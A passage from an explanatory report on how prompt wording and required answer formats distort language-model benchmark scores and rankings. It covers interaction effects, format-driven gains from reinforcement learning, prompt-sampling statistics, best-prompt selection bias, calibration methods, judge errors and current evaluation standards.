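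AISI also notes that malicious users differ in skill and resources. A capability that appears only after weeks of expert prompting poses a different risk from one that appears as soon as someone deletes "reply with one letter". Format failures usually hide capabilities of the second kind, so the low scores they cause are a particularly poor basis for claiming that a model is safe.

For other purposes, the score with the format is the right one. A company whose software needs JSON should test models in that format, because an ability that disappears in its product is no use to it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends in its *Best Practice* (2026) using the same scoring rules for every model in all cases. It recommends identical prompts when the aim is to learn how models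 respond to a given prompt, but not necessarily when the aim is to learn what each model can do, because an evaluator learns little about a model's abilities from a prompt that suits it badly.

### Separating the model from the prompt

A simple equation shows when a badly chosen prompt will also mislead people about which model is better. For model m and prompt p:

score(m, p) = μ + M(m) + P(p) + I(m, p) + ε

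Here μ is the average score over all models and prompts. M(m) is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and P(p) is the same difference for the prompt. I(m, p) is the interaction, or how much better or worse this model does with this prompt than those averages would predict. ε is item noise, which comes from the choice of questions and randomness in the answers.

When models A and B both get prompt p, the difference between their scores is

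score(A, p) − score(B, p) = [M(A) − M(B)] + [I(A, p) − I(B, p)] + noise

P(p) has canceled out, so a prompt that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change their ranking. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that act as judges, where a judge's general strictness cancels out of comparisons between systems and only the interactions contribute to the error.

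An interaction between model and prompt can change which model scores higher. In this invented example, the average score is 70%, with model A 4 points above it and model B 4 points below. Prompt 1 adds 5 points and prompt 2 subtracts 5. The last two columns include an interaction of 6 points that favours B with prompt 1 and A with prompt 2.

| | A, no interaction (%) | B, no interaction (%) | A, with interaction (%) | B, with interaction (%) |
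|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 79 | 71 | 73 | 77 |
| Prompt 2 | 69 | 61 | 75 | 55 |

Without the interaction, A leads by 8 points with either prompt. With it, B leads by 4 points with prompt 1 and trails by 20 with prompt 2. Model A still has the higher average, 74% against 66%, but B has the higher best score, 77% against 75%. An evaluator choosing a model for users who write all kinds of prompts should prefer A. An evaluator measuring the most each model can do should rate B higher.

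The dispute over answer formats is largely about this interaction. If Fan is right that weaker models lose more, a required format widens the gaps between models and mostly preserves their order. If stronger models lose more because they comply more, the format narrows the gaps and can reverse the order, as in the earlier invented example of two models with different compliance rates. If the losses are scoring errors, the order depends on which models write answers in the form the scorer accepts.

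### How often rankings change

The most extreme ranking reversals come from embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers instead of writing an answer. A program can then find similar texts by comparing the lists. Many embedding models accept a short instruction describing the task. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small embedding models on 11 tasks, with about 40 prompts per task. By giving one model its best prompts and the other five their worst, they could put any of the six in first place, including the one that came last with the default prompts.

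To get this result, one person has to choose every model's prompts to favour one model. A company could do that in a report comparing its product with its rivals', but a developer submitting a model to a public leaderboard controls only that model's prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also tested this milder case. When bge-large used its best prompts and the other models used their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third.

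In both cases the models had different prompts, so P(p) did not cancel. The experiment is good evidence that selective prompting can distort a leaderboard, but weaker evidence about how often the models' ranking changes when they all get the same prompt.

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tests that directly, though on an unusual skill. The researchers asked models factual questions, then asked them again while supplying an answer from a software tool. The tool's answer was sometimes wrong, and the researchers measured how often a model that had been right kept its own answer. They used 542 questions and three wordings of the instructions.

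Averaged over the three wordings, the four instruction-tuned models kept their correct answers 6.5% to 17.1% of the time. Each model's rate varied by 7 to 15 percentage points between wordings, as much as most of the differences between models. The ranking of the models also changed with the wording. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate with the standard wording and the lowest with one of the paraphrases.

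Some of that movement may be noise. The measure counts only questions that a model first answered correctly from memory, and in one analysis Llama had 162 of these. At a rate of 10%, the standard error on 162 questions is 2.4 points, so a 15-point swing is well outside what chance would produce, but a 7-point swing is less certain. The wording of the first request also changed, so each wording selected a somewhat different set of questions. All four models were close to the bottom of the scale, where small changes are enough to reorder them.

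In a broader test, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta altered the text of eight benchmarks with typos, stray characters, added context and paraphrases, none of which changed the correct answer. Applying a single kind of alteration changed the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases. The main results cover eight models, which form 28 pairs. If a swap within any pair counts as a changed ranking and the pairs behave independently, a 3.5% chance of a swap in each pair would be enough to produce the 63% figure.

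In the same experiment, the effect of paraphrasing clearly differed between models. On six multiple-choice tests, the worst paraphrase lowered GPT-5's accuracy by an average of 5.7 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.4. GPT-5's reasoning was set to the minimum, so the difference may reflect that setting as much as the model.

Romanou and colleagues also report that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. They calculated the variance of the individual marks, each either right or wrong, so this does not mean that half of a score is due to wording. Suppose one model always solves the same 80% of the questions, and another solves each question with 80% of the prompts. By this measure, wording explains none of the first model's variance and all of the second's, yet both could score 80% with every prompt. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so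 some of the variance they attribute to wording is random.

Other studies found steadier rankings:

- *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models with more and less specific prompts. The typical model's overall score moved by 14% of the distance between the best and worst models. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between prompts was 0.68, which corresponds to about 16% of pairs swapping places. Some models moved as many as seven places, but strong and weak models remained clearly apart.
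- *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tried 58 prompts on six models that had to rate 2,780 items. The choice of model usually affected agreement with the reference ratings more than the choice of prompt, although one model did much better with four of the prompts.
- *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the novelty of what models write, used six wordings of its prompt. In most of the comparisons between wordings, the rankings agreed more than they would by chance, though Mistral Large 4's average rose from 5.2 with the standard wording to as much as 8.0 with another.

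In Messing's analysis of MMLU, four wordings gave average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and all the prompt terms together explained only 2.7% of the variance in the estimate. But Messing's method requires the wordings to share the same answer format and level of reasoning. Changing either may alter what the test measures, and Messing recommends treating such a change as a separate factor. The 2.7% therefore doesn't measure the effect of an answer-only instruction.

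The stability of rankings also varies between tasks within one study. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to a model acting as judge. Rankings never reversed on a test of open-ended conversation, but on a test of factual answers, models changed rank in 43% of the comparisons between prompts.

How often a change of prompt reverses two models' ranking depends heavily on how close the models are. Suppose each model's interactions with prompts are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If two models' averages over all prompts differ by 1 point, a randomly chosen prompt puts them in the wrong order 36% of the time. With a 5-point difference this happens about 4% of the time, and with 10 points almost never. New models often lead their rivals by only a point or two, which on a single prompt is weak evidence of which is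 better. A change of answer format can produce much larger interactions than a paraphrase, so it can reorder models that are further apart.

### Training that teaches the answer format

Comparisons between an older and a newer version of the same model have the same weakness. Developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the program rewards only answers in a certain form, the model also learns to use that form, and its score rises even if it solves no more problems. In the equation, training has raised the model's interaction with one kind of prompt, and a reader mistakes this for a rise in M.

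Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this suspicion about seven widely discussed papers in their essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared the papers' scores for models before training with scores for the same models from their developers or from standardised tests. In most of the papers the starting scores were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did in a proper test.

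One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, had attracted attention by reporting that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards. It reported a starting score of about 49% for the model, but Chandak and colleagues put it at 64.3%. The last column shows each reported gain minus the difference in starting scores.

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Gain over the higher starting score (points, approximate) |
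|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 14 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9 |
| Answers at random | 21.4 | 6 |
| The right format only | 16.4 | 1 |

On these figures, a better test of the original model would have shown almost all of the gain from training on format alone. But the subtraction uses the better test only for the original model. That test might have raised the trained model's score too, in which case the last column is too low. A fair comparison has to test both models the same way, which wasn't possible with the published scores the essay compared.

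*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compares original and trained versions of models whose developers released both. Mathematics benchmarks often ask for the final answer in a box drawn by a LaTeX command, and many scoring programs check the box first. Asked about a runner's speed, an original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version put the letter B in a box. A program that reads only boxes would mark only the second answer correct.

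Lyu scored the same outputs twice, first with extractors copied from public code and then with one that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place. The part of the gain that disappears with the second extractor is due to format. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the original gain. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead.

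The 82% applies to particular combinations of model, prompt and extractor. Lyu included only comparisons that showed a clear gain, and nearly all of that gain came from extractors that check for a boxed answer first, which their authors had not used on these tests. The figure therefore does not estimate how exaggerated published results are. On a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, format accounted for about 2% of the gain, plus or minus roughly 20 points. The original 32B model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, so training could do little to improve its formatting.

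Reinforcement learning can also improve the answers themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that accuracy rose with the share of boxed answers, but on three mathematics tests accuracy kept rising after that share levelled off. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports larger gains from its training method than from rewarding the format alone.

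*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that about 86% of the change in the model's internal features took place in the first 50 training steps, and that most of what the model learned early on was formatting. When training continued for 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under a lenient scorer, which gives credit for a correct answer even in the wrong format. Formatting therefore can't easily account for that rise. Researchers may disagree because a short training run mostly changes the format of a model's answers, while a longer one adds some real improvement.

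### Prompts that stop working

Keeping a benchmark's prompt fixed for years doesn't always make scores comparable, because new models can respond differently to the same wording. Anthropic advises developers to tone down commands such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Developers wrote such commands because earlier models used tools too rarely, but the newer models may respond by using them too often. A benchmark that kept the old wording would penalise the newer models for responding more strongly to it.

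Older evaluation methods sometimes no longer run on newer models. Evaluators used to force a format by *prefilling*, which means writing the first few words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. If the reply already begins with "The answer is (", the next token is very likely to be a letter. Starting the reply with an opening brace similarly steers the model toward JSON. Beginning with the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's service returns an error if the last message in a request is a partly written reply.

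Anthropic suggests asking for the format in the prompt, or enforcing it with a schema or a list of permitted labels. These replacements can change what the test measures. A prefilled "The answer is (" leaves no room for visible reasoning, whereas a model that only receives an instruction can ignore it and reason first. If an evaluator tested an older Claude model with a prefill and a newer one with an instruction, the difference between their scores would be

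[M(new) − M(old)] + [P(instruction) − P(prefill)] + [I(new, instruction) − I(old, prefill)] + noise

The second bracket no longer cancels, so part of the apparent progress may come from the change of method. Models before Claude 4.6 accept both methods, so the evaluator can remove that bracket by retesting the older model with the instruction, but the interaction remains. Nobody outside Anthropic can find out how a newer Claude model would have scored with the prefill, so evaluators have to end the old series of scores and start a new one.

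## How to control for prompt effects in a benchmark

An evaluator can't remove the effect of the prompt, because a model has to receive the question in some wording. But the evaluator can choose which prompts to use and how to combine their scores. There are four main policies:

| Policy | What the score measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt for all models | How the models respond to that prompt | The prompt may suit some models better than others |
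| The average over many prompts | How a model does with ordinary variation in wording | A few very bad prompts can pull the average down |
| Each model's best prompt | What a model can do when someone tunes the prompt for it | The score depends on how hard the evaluator searched |
| Free-form answers, formatted or judged afterwards | Whether a model solves the problem, whatever form its answer takes | The extra step can introduce errors |

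### Three prompts and two models

The choice of policy can decide which model wins. In this invented example, the scores are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 70 | 58 | 72 | 66.7 | 58 |
| Model B | 68 | 67 | 69 | 69 | 68.0 | 67 |

Model A has the higher score on its best prompt, but model B has the higher mean and the higher worst-case score. With one fixed prompt, A wins if the designer happened to choose prompt 1 or 2, and B wins if it was prompt 3. "Typical" performance is also ambiguous, because B has the higher mean but A has the higher median (70 against 68).

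If these three prompts are a sample of the many that people might write, B's lead is also very uncertain. A scores 4 and 3 points higher than B on two of the prompts and 11 points lower on the other. B's average lead is 1.3 points, with a standard error of 4.8, so a few more prompts could easily reverse it.

The fourth policy might change the result again. Suppose prompt 3 asks for a bare letter, and the scorer rejected A's answers to 12% of the questions because A named the correct option in a full sentence. A more tolerant scorer would raise A from 58% to 70% on that prompt, and A would lead on all three. But if A got those questions wrong because the instruction stopped it from reasoning, a more tolerant scorer wouldn't help. The evaluator would have to let both models answer freely and extract the letters afterwards.

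Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that evaluators should choose the measure according to the purpose of the test. A developer who is building one application with a fixed prompt should compare models by their best prompts. A company presenting a new model should report the average. For a chatbot or other product in which users write all kinds of prompts, they propose a score that combines the two:

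combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

With scores written as fractions, A gets 0.72 × (1 − 0.053) = 0.682 and B gets 0.69 × (1 − 0.010) = 0.683. A's higher peak almost exactly makes up for its lower average.

They tested this on 39 tasks, most with more than 175 paraphrases of the instruction. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for first at 74% when each model was scored on its best prompt, but they averaged only 17% and 15% across prompts. In most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction differed from the top three by average score or by best-prompt score.

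Some of these differences probably come from scoring. When Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo which of two words was longer, it scored 4% with one prompt and 70% after they put quotation marks around the words. Guessing would give about 50%, so 4% suggests the scorer rejected most answers. An average over many prompts includes such scoring failures along with real mistakes, so it makes sense to fix the scorer before sampling prompts.

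### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average also doesn't show how a model's successes are spread over the questions. Suppose model X answers the same 60% of questions correctly under every wording and always fails the rest. Model Y has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly under any given wording. Both average 60%. If a user tries five wordings of each question, X gets at least one correct answer on 60% of the questions and Y on 99%. But X is right all five times on 60% of the questions, and Y on only 8%.

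Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, turn this into a general method. They define a question's *accessibility*, *a*, as the share of equivalent wordings with which the model answers it correctly. For *k* randomly chosen wordings, they calculate two averages over all the questions:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − a)^k

Reliable@k = average of a^k

Access@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that they all do. Each model has a curve showing the share of questions that it answers correctly with at least a given fraction of the wordings. If two models have the same average and their curves cross exactly once, the model with more consistent successes provably has a Reliable@k at least as high as the other's and an Access@k no higher, for every *k* above 1. Apart from ties, the two measures therefore rank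 the models in opposite orders.

The study tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks, rewording the questions but not changing the instructions or scoring. Its results therefore don't show the effect of an answer format, though the same calculation works for any set of equivalent prompts. Among 118 pairs of models with averages within two points of each other, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders in 53% of pairs.

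That figure is less surprising than it sounds, because with two attempts the measures always add up to twice the average (1 − (1 − a)² + a² = 2a). So when two models have the same average, if one leads on one measure, it trails by the same amount on the other. The sizes of the two gaps are more informative, and both exceeded two points in only 11 of the 118 pairs. The largest reversal was between two 8-billion-parameter models on MMLU, where Llama 3 led Llama 3.1 by 10.0 points on Reliable@5 and trailed it by 9.3 on Access@5.

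Guessing can inflate Access@k on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses at random among four options each time has a 76% chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts. Access@k is useful when there is a way to recognise a correct answer, such as running a set of tests on a computer program. When nobody checks the output, Reliable@k is closer to what users need.

Rewording a prompt changes whether a model answers correctly more often than rerunning the same prompt does. In a smaller experiment, Faghih and colleagues compared the two at the same randomness setting. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The gap was statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. An evaluator who repeats one prompt five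 times will therefore overestimate how reliable the model is for people who word their prompts differently.

### A procedure, in order

An evaluator who wants to know whether an answer format is lowering a score, and by how much, can take these steps:

1. **Run free-form and formatted versions on the same questions.** Keep the model version, thinking setting and token limit the same, and compare the marks question by question with McNemar's test. Run the free-form version twice, because the differences between those two runs show how many marks change by chance.
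2. **Log how each answer failed.** Record whether it followed the format, whether it reached the token limit and whether the scorer found an answer. Rerun the format with a higher limit if many answers were cut off. NAAIMES, the international network of government evaluators, also recommends keeping every prompt and output, along with the model version, the provider and all the settings.
3. **Add a matched-prose control.** If the format also asks for extra content, request the same content in ordinary prose. In Fan's tests, this control separated the effect of the extra content from the effect of JSON.
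4. **Check the scorer by hand.** Read the answers to every question that got different marks in the two versions, and a random sample of the others.
5. **Sample prompts.** Write several equivalent wordings of each format instruction and check that they mean the same thing. Keep the formats separate, so that an answer-only prompt and a prompt that allows reasoning don't end up in the same average.
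6. **Report the spread.** Give the average, the best and worst scores, the number of prompts and the standard error, and publish the prompts.

In a 500-question test where 60 questions get different marks in the two versions, the hand check means reading only 120 answers. It doesn't cover the questions marked wrong both times, where the scorer may have missed a correct answer in one version or both. If an evaluator reads 100 of those answers and finds no scoring errors, the error rate across all of them could still be as high as 3%.

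The steps are in this order because the problems checked for first can be mistaken for those checked for later. An answer cut off by the token limit looks like a reasoning error, and a scorer that rejects an answer over a unit or a bracket makes the model look sensitive to wording. Sampling 20 prompts before finding such a fault would only measure its effect more precisely.

### How many prompts are enough

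Messing's formula for the variance of a score, with the question variance written out for answers that are either right or wrong, gives this standard error:

SE = √(s²/K + p(1 − p)/N)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the model's scores across prompts, *K* is the number of prompts, *p* is the model's accuracy and *N* is the number of questions. Suppose *s* is 4 points, *p* is 0.7 and *N* is 500:

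| Prompts | Variance from prompts | Variance from questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few prompts. Even an unlimited number of prompts would leave an error of 2.0 points, because the test has only 500 questions.

The right number of prompts depends on *s*, which varies a lot between models. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) changed only the layout of prompts for ten classification and multiple-choice tasks. The standard deviation across layouts averaged about 5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1 point for GPT-4.1. If *s* is 1, the error is 2.3 points with one prompt and 2.1 with 20, so the extra prompts are hardly worth running. A pilot with five or so prompts will show roughly how large *s* is.

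Twenty paraphrases written by one language model may be too similar to count as random draws, which would make the calculated error too small. An evaluator comparing two models on the same prompts should calculate *s* from the differences between their scores.

### Many prompts for the price of one

Testing every question with every wording in every version is expensive. With 500 questions, 20 wordings and three versions (free-form, JSON and matched prose), each model has to produce 30,000 answers.

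If only the average matters, the evaluator can avoid nearly all of that extra work by giving each question one randomly chosen wording. With 20 wordings, each covers about 25 of the 500 questions. The standard error is still about 2.2 points, but each version takes only 500 answers. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the average performance of OpenAI's models this way, repeating the draw 20 times. When comparing models, the evaluator should give every model the same wording of each question.

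This shortcut reveals little about the spread, because 25 questions are far too few to score one prompt accurately. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method for estimating the spread. It is based on an idea from educational testing, where statisticians compare students who answered different exam questions.

PromptEval first selects a small share of all the possible pairs of prompt and question, so that every prompt and every question appears about equally often. It then fits a formula to the marks. In the simplest version, each prompt has a number θ for how well it works and each question has a number β for how hard it is:

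probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If a question has β = 0.2, a prompt with θ = 1.0 gives the model a 69% chance of answering it correctly, and a prompt with θ = 0.5 gives it 57%. The fitted formula predicts the results for prompt-question pairs that the evaluator didn't run. Each prompt's estimated score combines its actual results with these predictions, and the scores show how performance varies across prompts. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt's text, so that results for one prompt help estimate the scores of similar ones.

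MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing 100 prompts on all of them would take about 1.4 million answers. PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across prompts with only as many answers as two ordinary single-prompt runs would need. The middle of the distribution was easy to estimate, but the extremes, which show the best and worst cases, usually needed more data. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5th percentile as what a user with no experience of writing prompts might get.

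The simple formula assumes that a better prompt helps on every question by the same amount on the scale of θ. Answer-only instructions break this assumption because they can sharply lower a model's accuracy on arithmetic while barely affecting its recall of facts. An evaluator should therefore apply the method to each answer format separately.

The same researchers also ran 15 open-weight models with all 100 prompts. Within a single MMLU subject, most models' scores varied by around 10 points. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the scores varied much less, and Llama 3 70B came first with every prompt. A fixed prompt can therefore be enough to identify a clear winner on a broad test but still be a poor basis for claims about one subject.

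According to Faghih and colleagues, *ReliableEval* (2025), by Lior, Habba and colleagues, estimates how many times an evaluator must resample the prompt to get a stable result. It calls its statistical approach the "method of moments"; moments are summaries of a distribution, such as its mean and variance. In a simple case, the standard-error formula can give such an estimate. If *s* is 4 points in a pilot and the evaluator wants the prompts to contribute an error of no more than 1 point, then 4²/K must be at most 1, which takes at least 16 prompts.

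Faghih and colleagues also found a way to measure accessibility with no more model calls than an ordinary run, by testing two wordings of half the questions. On all their benchmarks except MATH-500, where they had only 106 questions, this estimated average accessibility about as precisely as an ordinary run estimates accuracy.

### The search for the best prompt

Using each model's best prompt seems the fairest way to measure what models can do, but it is also the easiest policy to get wrong. For example, tuning the prompt on the questions that produce the final score can inflate that score. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an evaluator tries each on a different set of 100 questions. The highest score will be about 8 or 9 points too high on average, just by chance. Using the same questions for all the prompts reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

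Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to confirm the chosen prompt on new questions. NAAIMES calls failing to separate the tuning questions from the final scoring questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 2–5 questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a 500-question benchmark, that leaves 100–150 questions for the final score, and the error from the choice of questions rises from 2.0 points to about 4. NAAIMES adds that a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

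Unequal effort in choosing prompts is harder to prevent. Suppose two models are equally good and their true scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points. A model's score with the best of 5 prompts will be about 4.7 points above its average, and with the best of 50 about 9.0 points above. A developer who tries 50 prompts on its own model and 5 on a rival's will therefore report a lead of about 4 points. Testing on new questions won't expose the problem, because the better prompt will also raise scores on those questions.

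Trying the same number of prompts on each model is fairer but doesn't guarantee equal effort, since an evaluator who knows one model well will write better prompts for it. The benchmark report should at least state how many prompts the evaluator tried on each model and who wrote them. NAAIMES recommends recording every change to the prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

Small tests often fail to identify the best prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang et al., 2026) compared 20 prompts on GSM8K and MMLU, using three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. It ranked the prompts on five random samples of questions and checked whether the same one won each time. Even with 200 questions per sample, the five samples produced three to five different winners. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, every sample had a different winner.

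The full rankings were more stable, with correlations between samples averaging 0.60 to 0.91 at that size. Du and colleagues explain that bad prompts reliably ranked low, while good prompts with similar scores kept changing places. Choosing the second-best prompt by mistake therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, but an evaluator shouldn't claim that one wording is the best.

Some of the instability may come from faults in the test. With 200 questions, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 31% to 35% of the GSM8K problems on average using the prompts chosen for it. In Sun and colleagues' test, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 48% even when they stopped it after 150 tokens. Du and colleagues' prompts also differed in how much reasoning they asked for and in the required output, so truncated or misread answers could have affected some prompts more than others.

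They propose choosing prompts by a cautious score, which is the average minus its standard error across samples:

cautious score = average − z × σ/√K

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of a prompt's scores, *K* is the number of samples and *z*, which was 1 in their tests, sets the size of the penalty. They chose a prompt using four samples and tested it on the fifth. The evidence that the cautious score helps is weak. Compared with choosing by the average alone, it did better in 6 of 18 settings, worse in 4 and the same in 8. The largest gain, from 22.8% to 31.2% for Qwen on GSM8K, came from samples of only 50 questions. They write that the method always matched or improved the results on GSM8K, but their figures include two losses there.

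### Making the answers more stable

Developers can also try to make the model less sensitive to the prompt, which would reduce the problem for every policy. Seleznyov and colleagues compared five ways to do this on eight open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They varied layout features such as capital letters, spacing and option labels. Their baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

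- *Batch calibration* corrects a model's general preference for certain answers. It calculates the average log-probability of each option over a batch of questions and subtracts that average before choosing. It raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly narrowed the gap between the best and worst layouts for six.
- *Template ensembles* average the option probabilities over several layouts. They narrowed the gap for four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout can distort the average.
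- *Sensitivity-aware decoding* penalises answers whose probabilities change when random words in the input change. It had the worst average rank of the four methods and the baseline that the researchers ranked by the quality of their answers.
- *Fine-tuning on varied layouts* raised accuracy the most but narrowed the gap for only one model.
- *Fine-tuning with a consistency penalty*, which also trains the model to give similar answers in different layouts, had lower accuracy and a wider gap than fine-tuning on varied layouts alone.

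Batch calibration can change a model's answer. Suppose a layout pushes the model towards "yes", so that "yes" has an average log-probability of −0.2 and "no" has −1.8. On one question the values are −0.5 for "yes" and −1.0 for "no", so the model would answer "yes". Subtracting the averages gives −0.3 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no", which changes the answer to "no".

Batch calibration assumes that the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the options. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one option correct for 90% of the questions, the method ranked below the ordinary prompt. It also needs access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models don't always provide, and it doesn't work for written answers.

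For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, they used a majority vote over several layouts instead. The average gap between layouts fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. But the score then measures a system that asks the model the same question several times. That is appropriate for a product that works this way, but it understates how much results vary for someone who asks only once.

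Seleznyov and colleagues also advise evaluators to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options where possible, because generated answers varied more with the layout. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across layouts was about 16 points with generated answers and 1.5 with probabilities. Hua and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, with steadier scores when models wrote out their answers. The difference is probably due to marking, since Seleznyov and colleagues required the generated text to match the key exactly, whereas Hua and colleagues had another model judge its meaning. Comparing probabilities also prevents a model from reasoning in its answer, so the advice suits simple classification better than mathematics.

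### Errors in judging and reformatting

Free-form answers avoid most of these problems, but a person or program still has to mark them. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% will score 69.5%, and a model with a true accuracy of 40% will score 44%. The judge's errors reduce the gap between the models from 30 points to 25.5 but don't change their order.

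Judge errors distort the comparison more when their rate depends on the format. If the judge accepts 95% of correct free-form answers but only 85% of correct JSON answers, a model with 70% accuracy in both will appear to lose 7 points under JSON. Evaluators who check only free-form answers by hand would miss this, so they should check a sample from each format.

The wording of a judge's prompt also affects the results. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 versions of the instructions for judging open-ended answers from four models of similar ability. The ranking of the four models changed with 36% of the versions. A judge that only compares an answer with a key has less to decide, so its results should depend less on the wording.

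*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests for another kind of error by giving the judge exact duplicates of an item and measuring how often the scores differ. Since the content is identical, any difference must come from randomness in the judge. A judge that passes this test can still be inaccurate, because it could make the same mistake every time.

NAAIMES recommends comparing the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample, and mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses that sample to correct the score. In its basic form, the judge marks every answer and people mark a few hundred. If the judge's marks are 2 points too high on the answers that people checked, the evaluator subtracts 2 points from the full score. The standard error then includes the uncertainty of the correction.

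A reformatting request that repeats the question, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, gives the model another chance to solve it. For measurement, this second request should contain only the first answer and the required format. The evaluator can then check by hand that the final answer matches the first.

### What current standards recommend

Published standards differ mainly in how much they leave to the evaluator. *OLMES* (2024) is the closest to a fixed-prompt policy. It specifies how to lay out each question, which worked examples to include, how to pose the task and how to adjust the probabilities of the answer options, with reasons for each choice. Anyone who follows it can compare new results directly with earlier *OLMES* results. The 2024 version covers multiple-choice questions and leaves written answers and step-by-step reasoning to future work, so it doesn't specify how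 to test the formats that cause the largest drops in score.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft US government guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Its recommendations are voluntary, and NIST asked which were already established practice and which were still emerging.

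A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and divide the variation in scores among its sources. NIST demonstrated them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. These statistical models resemble the formula in PromptEval, and an evaluator could add a term for the prompt in much the same way.

NAAIMES builds on the draft AI 800-2 and covers elicitation in more detail. It states that evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start. It also recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed answers, to find formatting errors and misunderstood instructions that aren't visible in a total score. Small evaluators may not have the resources to do all of this, and NAAIMES does not specify which steps they should prioritize.

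### When the format is part of the job

If software will read the output, a judge that accepts broken JSON will overestimate how well the system works. NAAIMES advises evaluators to match real-use conditions, including the prompt format, as far as is practical.

It is still worth recording accuracy and compliance separately, because they call for different remedies. Take two invented models, and assume that whether an answer is correct has nothing to do with whether it is valid JSON:

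| | Correct in any form (%) | Valid JSON (%) | Correct and valid (%) | Correct and valid, with one retry after invalid JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80 | 98 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| Model D | 86 | 85 | 73.1 | 84.1 |

C is the better choice for software that accepts only the first output. But a program can detect invalid JSON without knowing the right answer, so it can ask the model to try again. If the second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, D overtakes C. A company that saw only the combined scores, 78.4% for C and 73.1% for D, would choose C and miss the easy improvement from retrying.

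Constrained decoding could also fix D's invalid output, but it might change the answers, so the company would have to test D again with the constraint on, using its product's schema and token limit.
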